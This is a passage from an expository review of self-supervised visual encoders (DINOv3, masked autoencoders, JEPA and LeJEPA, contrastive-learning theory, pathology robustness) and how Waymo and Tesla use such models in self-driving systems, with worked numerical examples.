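ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of objects, and Cityscapes and KITTI contain street scenes. The segmentation score measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over categories. DINOv3 is close to its rivals at naming what a picture shows and far ahead of the caption-trained encoders at locating things in it. The ViT-22B scores come from a slightly different procedure, so small differences from the other rows mean little. The comparison also comes from DINOv3's own developers. The linear layers needed labels even though the encoder did not, and *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cautions against describing such a pipeline as fully unsupervised.

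An encoder can score well on segmentation and still lose some local detail. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained models of four sizes with and without the iBOT patch loss. They tested whether patches from a small crop matched the right region of the original picture. The patch loss reduced matching accuracy by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points in the two smaller models, and raised it by 3.3 and 4.0 points in the two larger ones. In the larger models, however, it made colour and texture harder to read from the final layer. A smaller model with the patch loss also tended to mix up two similar dogs when they overlapped in a video.

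Gram anchoring repaired only some of this damage. In one of the smaller models, it raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, or to 40.8% when the first anchor came from a model trained without the patch loss. In a larger model, neither version consistently improved matching. Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor stabilises the similarities it already has but cannot supply missing information. Their models were trained only on ImageNet and were much smaller than the largest DINOv3, so the exact trade-off may differ in that model.

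### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder returns to pixels. A program hides most of the patches, typically about three-quarters, because a network could fill small gaps by copying colours from their surroundings. The encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves computation. A smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden patches:

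loss = average of (predicted pixel − actual pixel)²

This method needs no special protection against complete collapse, because the target pixels are fixed. *RECTOR* (2026), which uses masked modelling outside vision, calculates the loss when the encoder gives every input the same representation. The decoder's best prediction is then the average of the data, so its loss equals the data's variance. If a pixel is 0 in half the pictures and 1 in the other half, the decoder predicts 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. A single bit that distinguishes the two kinds of picture brings the loss to zero. The argument rules out only a completely uninformative encoder. An encoder can still lose details such as a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels and so adds little to the loss.

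Masked autoencoders are a strong starting point for fine-tuning, and they retain pixel information well. Weng and colleagues used one as a reference and could recover average colour and coarse pixel content from its deep layers. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct details such as leaf edges and road texture, even if a later task only needs to recognise trees and roads. Siméoni and colleagues report that later methods that predicted learned representations instead of pixels produced higher-level features.

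### Predicting representations, from I-JEPA to V-JEPA 2

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. It predicts the representation of hidden content. In the image version, I-JEPA, a context encoder processes the visible part of a picture. A target encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the context encoder's, computes the representations of the hidden regions. A predictor then estimates these representations from the visible part and the positions of the gaps. Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, write the usual loss as

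loss = average of ‖ŝ − sg(s)‖²

where ŝ is the prediction and s is the target. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the target as a fixed number, so backpropagation changes only the context encoder and the predictor.

For the photograph of a tree, the target can represent "leaves" without the position of each edge, so the predictor does not have to guess the edges. I-JEPA also works without hand-designed alterations such as colour distortion. However, the loss does not specify which details are unimportant, so the encoder may drop some that a later task needs.

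Video adds motion and the order of events. V-JEPA hides regions that extend over several frames, since neighbouring frames are so alike that a network could otherwise copy the missing patch from the next one. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the method and found that it did particularly well on tasks that depend on fine-grained motion, where large image models did worse. V-JEPA 2 used larger networks and curated video, and added a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. According to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 improved the representation of individual parts of a scene, partly by applying the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones.

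Siméoni and colleagues compared how well V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 classify video by training a small transformer on the output of each frozen encoder. On Something-Something V2, whose categories depend on how people move objects, V-JEPA 2 scored 73.8% and DINOv3 70.1%. On Kinetics-400, where the appearance of the scene is often enough to identify the activity, V-JEPA 2 scored 83.3% and DINOv3 87.8%. DINOv3 processes each frame separately, so only the added transformer could combine its information over time. The results suggest that pretraining on video helps an encoder with motion but doesn't improve it on every video task.

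The V-JEPA predictor can also estimate what comes next. *TAP-JEPA* (2026) describes how the predictor takes the representation of the frames so far and placeholders for a future moment, then outputs a representation of that moment without access to the future frame. However, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that better prediction does not prove that a representation keeps the distinctions a planner needs, such as whether a place is reachable.

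Evidence on other strengths is mixed. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites an analysis in which video models that predict representations handled corrupted pixels and hidden objects better than models that reconstruct pixels. But *CascadeJEPA* (2026) finds that existing JEPA models generally represent three-dimensional geometry less well than models trained to match different views.

### How JEPA training avoids collapse

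The JEPA loss still permits collapse. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) shows, for a similar loss, that a stop-gradient changes the gradient but not the value of the loss, so a constant output can still achieve the lowest possible loss. Gögl and Yau note that the moving average does not remove these solutions either. Whether a model collapses must therefore depend on the path training takes.

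De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analysed the start of that path. They considered a linear model whose encoder weights are close to zero, so that all inputs have nearly the same representation, and asked whether small differences would grow or fade. In the simplest case, the context encoder has one weight w, the target encoder has one weight v, and the predictor multiplies by a fixed number p. The weight w then changes at the rate

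rate of w = p × v × C − p² × w × A

C measures how closely the visible part varies with the whole input, and A measures how much the visible part varies by itself. The first term drives the weight away from zero, and the second makes it decay.

Suppose C and A are both 1, and w and v are both 0.1. With p = 0.5, the rate is 0.05 − 0.025 = +0.025, so the encoder begins to distinguish its inputs. With p = 2, the rate is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the encoder moves towards collapse. A predictor with large starting weights therefore risks collapse, because decay grows with the square of p. A real representation has many dimensions, and some can grow while others shrink.

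In this analysis, the moving average changes how quickly a difference grows or fades, but usually not which of the two happens. That complicates the common explanation that a slow-moving target prevents collapse. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the theory in about 800 training runs on tabular data. They compared the predicted number of growing directions with the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a representation uses. The correlation was about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

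The same study shows that a model with a lower training loss can learn worse representations. In one group of runs, the standard predictor reached an average loss of 0.000, but its representations had an effective rank of only 4.2 and gave 28.2% accuracy on the later task. A predictor designed to start by nearly copying its input had a much higher loss, 0.457, but its representations had an effective rank of 12.5 and gave 43.3% accuracy.

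The modified predictor also helped on images, raising I-JEPA's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 31.7% in short training runs. The advantage shrank when training lasted three times as long, and De Melo Costa and colleagues did not test the full I-JEPA recipe. Their proof covers only linear models, so the image results support the explanation but do not prove it.

Other methods add an explicit penalty for collapse. VICReg requires each dimension to vary across a batch and discourages different dimensions from carrying the same information. LeJEPA pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. The LeJEPA paper argues that this shape is the best for later tasks. In the short ImageNet runs, LeJEPA's penalty raised I-JEPA's accuracy to 29.2%, and combining the penalty with the modified predictor gave 32.2%.

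Representations can vary and still lack information that a task needs. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports such a failure on graphs, which are networks of linked items. The representations differed between categories and used many dimensions, but were constant within each category. Neither the training loss nor the usual checks for collapse could reveal the failure. In a street scene, an equivalent encoder would separate pedestrians from cars but give every pedestrian the same representation, whether standing or stepping off the kerb.

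### What each method tends to discard

What an encoder loses depends largely on what its training hides and what it has to predict.

| Method | What training hides or changes | What the model predicts | What it tends to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Crops, colours and sharpness | Which copy comes from the same photograph | Exact colour, position and fine detail |
| CLIP | The pairing of pictures and captions | Which caption belongs to which picture | Positions and anything that captions rarely mention |
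| DINOv3 | Parts of the picture outside each crop, and some patches | The teacher's category probabilities | Colour and texture, or differences between similar objects, depending on model size |
| Masked autoencoder | Most patches | The missing pixels | Small details that add little to the pixel error |
| I-JEPA | Regions of a picture | The representations of those regions | Detail that the visible part does not predict, and some 3D geometry |
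| V-JEPA 2 | Regions of a video across several frames | The representations of those regions | Unpredictable detail, and some of the appearance cues that image encoders retain |

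## Why does prediction without labels yield useful features, and when does it miss what matters?

Training without labels works well when the features that lower the loss are also the ones a later task needs. Unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this, but researchers have identified extra assumptions that would. When those assumptions don't hold, learning can go wrong.

### What pictures alone cannot determine

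Suppose the pictures in a collection vary only in the brightness of a car's paint and the car's distance from the camera, and these two quantities are independent. A disentangled representation stores each quantity in its own number, so moving the car changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can guarantee this for arbitrary data.

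The reason is easiest to see when both quantities follow a standard bell curve. Define two mixtures of them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Like the original pair, the mixtures u₁ and u₂ are independent and follow standard bell curves. A program could generate exactly the same collection of pictures from u₁ and u₂, although raising the brightness by 1 would change both numbers by 0.71. A learner that has only the pictures cannot tell which pair is the original. The general theorem gives infinitely many such mixtures for any two or more independent quantities with a smooth enough distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not solve the problem.

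The theorem concerns how a representation arranges information, and a mixed representation can still contain all of it. In the example, a linear probe recovers the brightness as (u₁ + u₂) / √2, though it might fail on a more complicated mixture. Real data may also have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit.

Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models. They used six methods on seven image data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Settings that worked on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials on another, so there was no reliable way to pick a good model without labels. All six methods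 were variants of one type of autoencoder, and the images were much simpler than street scenes.

Most of the image methods described earlier use more information than the theorem allows, namely which two crops came from the same photograph or which frames came from the same video. The theories that explain why these methods work rely on these pairs.

### Hidden classes

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the world contains hidden ("latent") classes, such as dogs and trees. A matching pair consists of two independent draws from one class, and the non-matching example comes from a class chosen at random. The later task must use the same classes. Under these assumptions, they prove that

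average classification loss ≤ (training loss − τ) / (1 − τ) + sampling error

where τ is the probability that two randomly chosen classes are the same. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, and a training loss of 0.28 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.2 plus the sampling error. The guarantee covers two-class tasks, averaged over the possible pairs of classes.

The proof uses a simple classifier that compares a new image with the average representation of each class. Contrastive training compares the image with single examples instead. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), replacing single examples with their average cannot increase it, so a low training loss ensures a low classification loss.

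Arora and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On two-class tasks, the average-based classifier scored 92.0% with contrastive features and 95.9% with features from supervised training. On all 100 classes, with five labelled examples of each, it scored 25.0% and 67.3% respectively. The researchers used the class labels to form the matching pairs, so the experiment tests the theory under its own assumptions but does not show how well training on unlabelled photographs would work.

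Even under these assumptions, training can prefer a useless encoder. Suppose an encoder gives red lights the representation (1, 2) and green lights (−1, 4), where the first number records colour and the second brightness. The first number alone separates the classes perfectly. For an image x, a match x⁺ and a non-match x⁻, take the loss

max(0, 1 − f(x)·f(x⁺) + f(x)·f(x⁻))

If x is red and x⁻ is green, the dot products are 5 and 7, and the loss is 3. If x is green and x⁻ is red, they are 17 and 7, and the loss is 0. When x and x⁻ have the same colour, which happens half the time, the loss is 1. The average loss is therefore 1.25, which is higher than the loss of 1 for a collapsed encoder that always returns (0, 0). An encoder that recorded only the colour, as 1 or −1, would do better than both, with an average loss of 0.5. The failure occurs when the network cannot represent that solution.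 Arora and colleagues give similar examples.

The theory also predicts that too many non-matching examples can do harm, since some will belong to the same class as the image. Arora and colleagues saw the benefit of adding more examples level off in their experiments. However, *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that later contrastive methods did better with large numbers of non-matching examples.

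With stronger assumptions, pairs can reveal the hidden classes. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) assumes that the classes barely overlap and allows no negative numbers in the representation. Training can then recover the true features, up to their order and scale. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the pairs supply information that single pictures lack.

### Pictures linked by alterations

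Two crops of one dog photograph share the same animal, lawn and light, so they are not independent draws from the class "dog". HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, therefore dropped the independence assumption. They imagine a graph in which each point is a possible altered version of a photograph. Two points are linked if the same photograph could produce both, and the link is stronger the more likely that is. Pictures of two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of pictures of similar bulldogs can connect them.

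Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that works from altered pictures, so it is small when alterations rarely make one class look like another. The second, ρ, measures how well connected each cluster of pictures is internally. If the representation has more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters, and the network can reach the lowest loss, the linear-probe error is at most of the order of

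α / ρ²

If we ignore the omitted constants and logarithms, α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1 give 0.1, and doubling ρ reduces that to 0.025. Stronger alterations tend to connect more pictures within a class, which raises ρ, but they can also connect different classes, which raises α. Nobody can inspect the full graph for real photographs, so the result explains why training can work but can't guarantee that a particular encoder is good.

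The contrastive loss in this theory is

loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

HaoChen and colleagues show that minimising this loss finds the strongest patterns of connection in the graph. A representation with few dimensions keeps only the strongest of these. In their experiments, the method matched or beat several established ones.

### How training can discard the colour of a traffic light

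HaoChen and colleagues do not discuss traffic lights, but their loss makes it possible to calculate what colour distortion does to one. Suppose half the photographs show a red light and half a green one, cropped so tightly that only the lit lamp is visible. With probability q, the program's alteration makes a red lamp look green or a green lamp look red. The encoder gives (1, c) to crops that look red and (1, −c) to crops that look green, so c measures how strongly it records colour. The loss works out as

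loss = −1 − 2(1 − 2q)²c² + c⁴

which is lowest when c = |1 − 2q|.

| Probability of a colour swap, q | Best value of c | Reduction in loss from recording colour | Lowest possible error in judging colour from an altered crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

At q = 0.5, recording colour does not lower the loss, and the best encoder gives red and green lights the same representation. An encoder with limited room for features can drop colour at a much lower q. Suppose it has room for one more feature, and the alterations disguise whether the lamp is round or an arrow in only 5% of crops. Recording the shape lowers the loss by 0.66, which is more than recording colour does at q = 0.1. The encoder therefore keeps the shape and drops the colour, although 90% of the altered crops still show the true colour.

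A real encoder has hundreds of dimensions, and many crops show the whole signal, where the position of the lit lamp identifies its colour. The calculation shows that training favours discarding colour, but not how much colour information a given encoder loses. Fine-tuning can restore the distinction if earlier layers still contain it, and developers can also choose weaker colour distortion.

### Small and rare objects

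An encoder can also miss an object that no alteration disguises, because a small or rare object has little effect on the average error. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 frame. If an encoder that misses pedestrians has a squared error 0.04 higher on those pixels, the average error over the frame rises by about 0.00002. With such a pedestrian in one frame in 50, the average over the whole data set rises by 0.0000004. If the road fills 40% of every frame, reducing the error on its surface by 0.0001 would lower the average by 0.00004, about a hundred times as much.

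Balancing the data by clustering, as in DINOv3, helps more with rare kinds of images than with small objects in ordinary images. Some driving researchers have instead focused the masking on pedestrians and vehicles.

Medical ultrasound offers some indirect evidence. Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues (2026), in *UltraBench 2*, compared pretrained encoders on 21 tasks and found that they tended to do worse on diseased tissue than on normal anatomy. Organs are usually larger and more clearly outlined than nodules or tumours, which may explain part of the gap, but judging whether a tumour is malignant is also harder than recognising an organ.

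### Should every feature have the same spread?

In the traffic-light example, the colour feature shrank before it disappeared. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that no feature should be smaller than the others. It aims for an evenly spread bell shape, called an isotropic Gaussian.

Part of their argument concerns linear probes that carry a penalty on large weights. Such a probe recovers only a fraction of a feature's effect, equal to variance / (variance + penalty). Take two representations with the same information and the same total variance, and a penalty of 0.1 per training example:

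| Representation | Variance of feature A | Variance of feature B | Effect recovered if the task depends on A | Effect recovered if the task depends on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 91% | 91% |
| Uneven | 1.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 50% |

The even representation has the better worst case, though the uneven one is better if the task depends on A. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any uneven representation, there is some task on which an even one has less of this bias. They extend the argument to classifiers that average over nearby examples, and find that the Gaussian is the best shape for these.

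Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that real tasks are not the worst case and have structure that an uneven representation can exploit. Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026), including Balestriero, also describe the result as worst-case in *LocaLeJEPA*. A carmaker knows many of its tasks in advance, so the guarantee is most useful for the needs it has overlooked.

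Das and Chaudhari also question whether LeJEPA reaches its target. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto random directions and checks whether each set of projections follows a bell curve. Using 64-dimensional representations and batches of 256 images, they searched for partly collapsed batches that would pass this check. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

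For representations spread evenly over r of d dimensions, the variance of the projections differs from one direction to another by an amount whose own variance is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For r = 48 and d = 64, this is 0.010. Random sampling produces a similar variation, 2/256 or about 0.008, even in a perfect Gaussian, so the check has little to detect. Using more directions changes neither number. With a batch of 1,024, the sampling variation falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

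These batches were deliberately constructed, but LeJEPA's features were also uneven in ordinary training. On a small version of ImageNet, their effective number of dimensions rose from 22.6 to 40.0 out of 64 during training.

The other objection is that LeJEPA's matching loss conflicts with its Gaussian target. In a Gaussian, the length of a representation is independent of its direction. The matching loss, however, is proportional to length² × disagreement, where disagreement measures how far apart the directions of an image's crops are. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter representations. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.5, and one must have length 1 and the other length 3. The loss is proportional to 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.4 if the first image has the longer representation, and to 9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.6 if the second does.

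In tests on 100 ImageNet categories, SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy. A penalty that enforced the Gaussian more strictly raised this to 79.98%, and dropping that penalty's requirement of independence, one of the Gaussian's properties, raised it further to 81.00%.

The disagreement is narrower than the preprint's title suggests. Das and Chaudhari's final method, PolarReg, still pushes the directions to be uniform and the lengths to follow those of a Gaussian. They prove that a representation meeting both conditions has nearly equal variance in every direction. On full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 78.8% after 400 passes through the data, 1.8 points above VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. It led LeJEPA itself by 1.6 points, but that comparison covers only 100 passes. The older iBOT method scored 79.8% with a smaller network. The preprint is recent, and the comparisons come from PolarReg's own developers.

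Tandon and colleagues raise the separate problem that an encoder can only approximate a Gaussian. Pixel values have limits, so a continuous encoder's representations stay within a limited region, whereas a Gaussian extends without limit. Their alternative, which spreads nearby representations evenly within a ball, also outperformed LeJEPA in their tests.

In PolarReg, Das and Chaudhari treated a short representation as a warning that an image was unusual. The method detected heavy pixelation almost perfectly but missed mild blur and changes in contrast. They attribute the misses to training on altered images, which had taught the encoder to ignore such changes.

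### Hospital signatures in pathology

Equal spread does not distinguish useful features from irrelevant ones. Pathology has good measurements of the problem, because laboratories stain and scan the same kinds of tissue differently. Pathology encoders learn from small tiles cut from scanned slides. Two crops of a tile share a stain and scanner, so an encoder can match the crops by the effects of either one, unless the alterations made to the crops disguise those effects.

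Such a feature can become a shortcut. Suppose 80% of the slides from one hospital show cancer, compared with 20% from another of the same size. A classifier that recognises only the hospital is right 80% of the time. If the proportions reverse, it is right only 20% of the time. A test on slides from the original two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Caris Life Sciences, compares encoders on the public benchmark PathoROB. PathoROB's robustness index measures the extent to which a tile's nearest neighbours share its biology but come from a different hospital. A high score means that biology shapes the representation more than the hospital does.

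| Encoder | Slides used in pretraining | Index on breast cancer slides (Camelyon) | Average over three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.861 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.814 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.630 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.598 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.469 |

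Li and colleagues at Caris conclude that most encoders group the Camelyon tiles by hospital before grouping them by the presence of cancer. The evidence is clearest for the three encoders with scores below 0.5. Among the six older encoders, the average index rises with the number of slides. But HERO scored highest with fewer than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2, so the number of slides is probably not the only factor.

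HERO's developers changed the usual training in several ways. They sorted 1.126 billion tiles into 10,000 visual clusters and capped the number taken from each, which left 500 million. Without the cap, large specimens would have dominated. Tissue from the female genital tract, for example, made up 7% of the slides but 27% of the tiles. They also separated the dyes in each crop and varied their strength at random, so that the encoder could not rely on the stain. This is useful because the shade of a dye depends partly on the laboratory, but the same kind of alteration can remove the colour of a traffic light. Training used the DINO and iBOT losses, followed by Gram anchoring.

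The comparison does not show which of these changes made HERO more robust, as its developers acknowledge. They ran HERO themselves and took the other encoders' PathoROB scores from a public leaderboard. Despite its gain in robustness, HERO was less accurate than UNI2 on a set of ten classification and segmentation tasks, averaging 0.780 compared with 0.793.

A stricter test, PLISM, uses the same piece of tissue scanned on different machines or stained in different ways. An encoder succeeds if the matching tile is among the ten candidates it places nearest. HERO's typical success rate was 79.3% when only the scanner changed, 42.4% when only the stain changed, and 28.0% when both did. The best rates among the other encoders were, in the same order, 74.4%, 32.7% and 16.6%.

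## How do self-driving systems use these models?

A self-driving car needs a good representation of the road, and it also has to choose a path and a speed several times a second. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, divide the task into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Perception locates the car and identifies what is around it, prediction estimates what other road users will do, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Control then turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

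Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. Perception locates both, prediction estimates how likely the cyclist is to swing out, planning sets a lower speed, and control applies the brakes.

### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. SAE is an engineering body, and regulators and companies widely use its levels. Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person has to watch the road throughout.

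From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can't rely on a person to take over, so it must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. It works only in permitted areas and conditions, while a Level 5 system has no such limits. The levels describe who does the work, and a higher level does not mean better driving.

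Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is a Level 2 system in customers' cars, because the driver must supervise it. Tesla also runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla's head of AI said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) that 1.3 million vehicles had Full Self-Driving and that the driverless service covered Austin, Houston and Dallas.

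### From separate modules to a single network

In a modular system, engineers build each stage separately and decide what passes between the stages. Perception might give the planner a list of boxes, each with a type, a position and a speed. Suppose a detector is 40% sure that a shape between two parked cars is a child, but lists only objects above 50%. The shape is left off the list, so the planner does not slow down, even though a 40% chance of a child is a good reason to slow down. Engineers can pass on the probability too, but they have to anticipate every kind of uncertainty that might matter. Elluswamy considers this technically possible but doubts it works well in practice.

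End-to-end driving removes these fixed interfaces. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes it as using jointly trained networks to map raw sensor inputs directly to the vehicle's motion. If the planned path goes too close to the child, backpropagation carries the error back through these networks and adjusts the weights that process the pixels between the parked cars. However, engineers have no list of boxes to inspect when the car brakes for no obvious reason, unless they also train the network to produce one.

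Many current designs lie between these extremes. A company can train its whole system together and still have it output objects and lanes for engineers or other software to check.

### Where the training targets come from

Some parts of a driving system can learn directly from recorded drives, while others still need people or another model to provide the target.

| Part of the system | Training target | Self-supervised? |
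|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Hidden or altered parts of pictures, or captions | Yes with pictures alone; captions are weak supervision |
| Prediction of other road users | Where they went next | Yes, though labels may have helped to locate them |
| Imitation of logged driving | What the driver did next | Only loosely, since a person demonstrated the answer |
| Vision-language model | Words in web text and captions, then answers about driving | Largely in pretraining, usually not in fine-tuning |
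| Learned simulator | The next sensor readings | Yes |
| Model trained on automatic labels | Another model's output | No |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | No fixed target; a reward for good driving | No |

Predicting how other road users will move is much like predicting the next word. MotionLM, a Waymo model that Vanhoucke describes, treats a path as a sentence whose words are small movements. Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to pass to the left or the right of a traffic island. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict a path through the middle of the island, just as it would predict grey for an uncertain pixel, whereas a model that predicts probabilities can give each side a probability of 0.5.

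Imitation learning trains the planner to copy recorded driving, including any bad habits. Vanhoucke warns that an incomplete objective can lead to undesirable behaviour and safety hazards. In his slides, he suggests training the model further on people's rankings of its outputs, as is done with chatbots. In his examples, the pretrained model gets too close to pedestrians and other cars, but yields after the further training.

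Small errors can also take a planner that imitates human drivers into situations missing from its training data. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a heading error of 1 degree is about half a metre off course after two seconds. Recordings of good drivers rarely include such positions, so the planner has little to copy and its next error may be larger.

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recording. The next frame always comes from the recording, whatever the planner does, so the drift never appears. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change its next input. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, acknowledged that a model trained on drivers' data can look "amazing" in open-loop tests without driving well.

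### Learned simulators and rewards

Closed-loop testing usually takes place in a simulator, since letting a planner make mistakes on real roads is dangerous. Elluswamy explained that Tesla trains its simulator on the same kind of recordings as its planner by rearranging the inputs and outputs:

planner: past video → next action

simulator: past video + action → next video

The recording already contains the video that comes next, so nobody has to label it. The two networks then run in a loop, in which one chooses an action based on the video and the other generates the video that follows. Tesla used the simulator to rerun a scene from an old recording in which its software had driven too close to a pedestrian, to check that a newer version left more room. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a planner inside a simulator. They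 tried both a learned simulator and one that reprojects recorded images to new viewpoints, and used the approach in a driver-assistance system.

Waymo (2026) built its simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught it to generate readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange traffic, or test what would have happened if the car had not yielded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Simulating such scenes is useful because they are rare, but their rarity also makes it hard to check the simulated sensor readings against real ones.

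A simulator can look realistic and still show the wrong consequences of an action. *ReSim* (2025) found that driving simulators trained only on expert driving tend to produce futures that are consistently safe but inaccurate. If the recordings never show a car steering into a barrier, the simulator may show that car staying safely on the road. A planner trained in that simulator could learn that steering into a barrier is harmless. *ReSim* therefore added dangerous driving from other simulations to the training data.

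In reinforcement learning, people or another model must also decide what counts as good driving. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress, minus 1,000 points for a collision. A manoeuvre that gains 5 metres with a 0.3% risk of a collision has an expected reward of 5 − 3 = 2, so training favours it. If the penalty is 2,000 points, the expected reward is 5 − 6 = −1, and training discourages the same manoeuvre. Real rewards have many more terms, but setting them involves similar judgements.

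### How Waymo's system would handle a burning car

Waymo described its overall design in December 2025. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the disclosure came after deadly incidents involving pets. A spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press and said the company wanted to explain to AI specialists how its technology differed from its competitors'. The description below of how the system works internally comes from Waymo.

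Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, with clear lanes past it. Waymo calls the whole set of networks that handles this scene the Waymo Foundation Model.

The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a list of objects, information about what they are, and embeddings that hold details the list leaves out. With the burning car, the lidar readings may show an obstacle with enough room to pass. The geometry of the scene resembles that of an ordinary breakdown.

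The Driving VLM, a vision-language model, adds information that the geometry lacks. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data and tasks. A model trained only on driving recordings would probably represent burning cars poorly because they rarely appear there, but they are common in news photographs and written accounts. The VLM can therefore recognise a burning car and signal that the self-driving car should turn around or take another route. Waymo acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that such models are too slow for real-time control and have poor spatial understanding on their own. At about 30 miles per hour, a car would travel 13 metres during a one-second delay, so the faster encoder has to handle any sudden danger.

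The World Decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do, such as a driver ahead braking to avoid the smoke, and to produce a detailed map and possible paths for the car. The VLM's signal can lead the system to choose a path that turns around over one that uses the clear lane. Separate software checks the chosen path before the car follows it. Waymo does not explain how the decoder weighs a warning about fire against an open lane, or how often such warnings are wrong.

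The full-size models are too big to run in a car. Waymo adapts the Foundation Model into three large "teachers", called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, and trains a smaller "student" from each. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates situations to test it in, and the Critic looks for poor driving in the logs. This training, called distillation, works much like the student and teacher in DINO, except that the teacher is a larger model that has already been trained. Waymo does not publish its loss, but a common choice is the same cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 to slowing down, 0.3 to turning around and 0.1 to driving on. A student that assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 1.26, while one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.90, the lowest possible value. A recording contains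 only the action that the driver took, so it could not teach the student that turning around was also reasonable. However, the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

If a Waymo car drove past the fire and the Critic flagged it, Waymo would generate a better response, such as turning around, and add it to the Driver's training data. Waymo would then test the retrained Driver in the Simulator before release. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but now has far more recordings from its driverless cars. The Driver therefore increasingly learns by imitating the system's own driving, after software has found and replaced the mistakes.

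### Tesla's camera-based network

Tesla's cars use cameras but no lidar or radar. Elluswamy described one large network that takes in camera video, navigation maps, the car's own motion and sound, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In his example, seven cameras and 30 seconds of history amount to about 2 billion input tokens, which the network must reduce to two output tokens.

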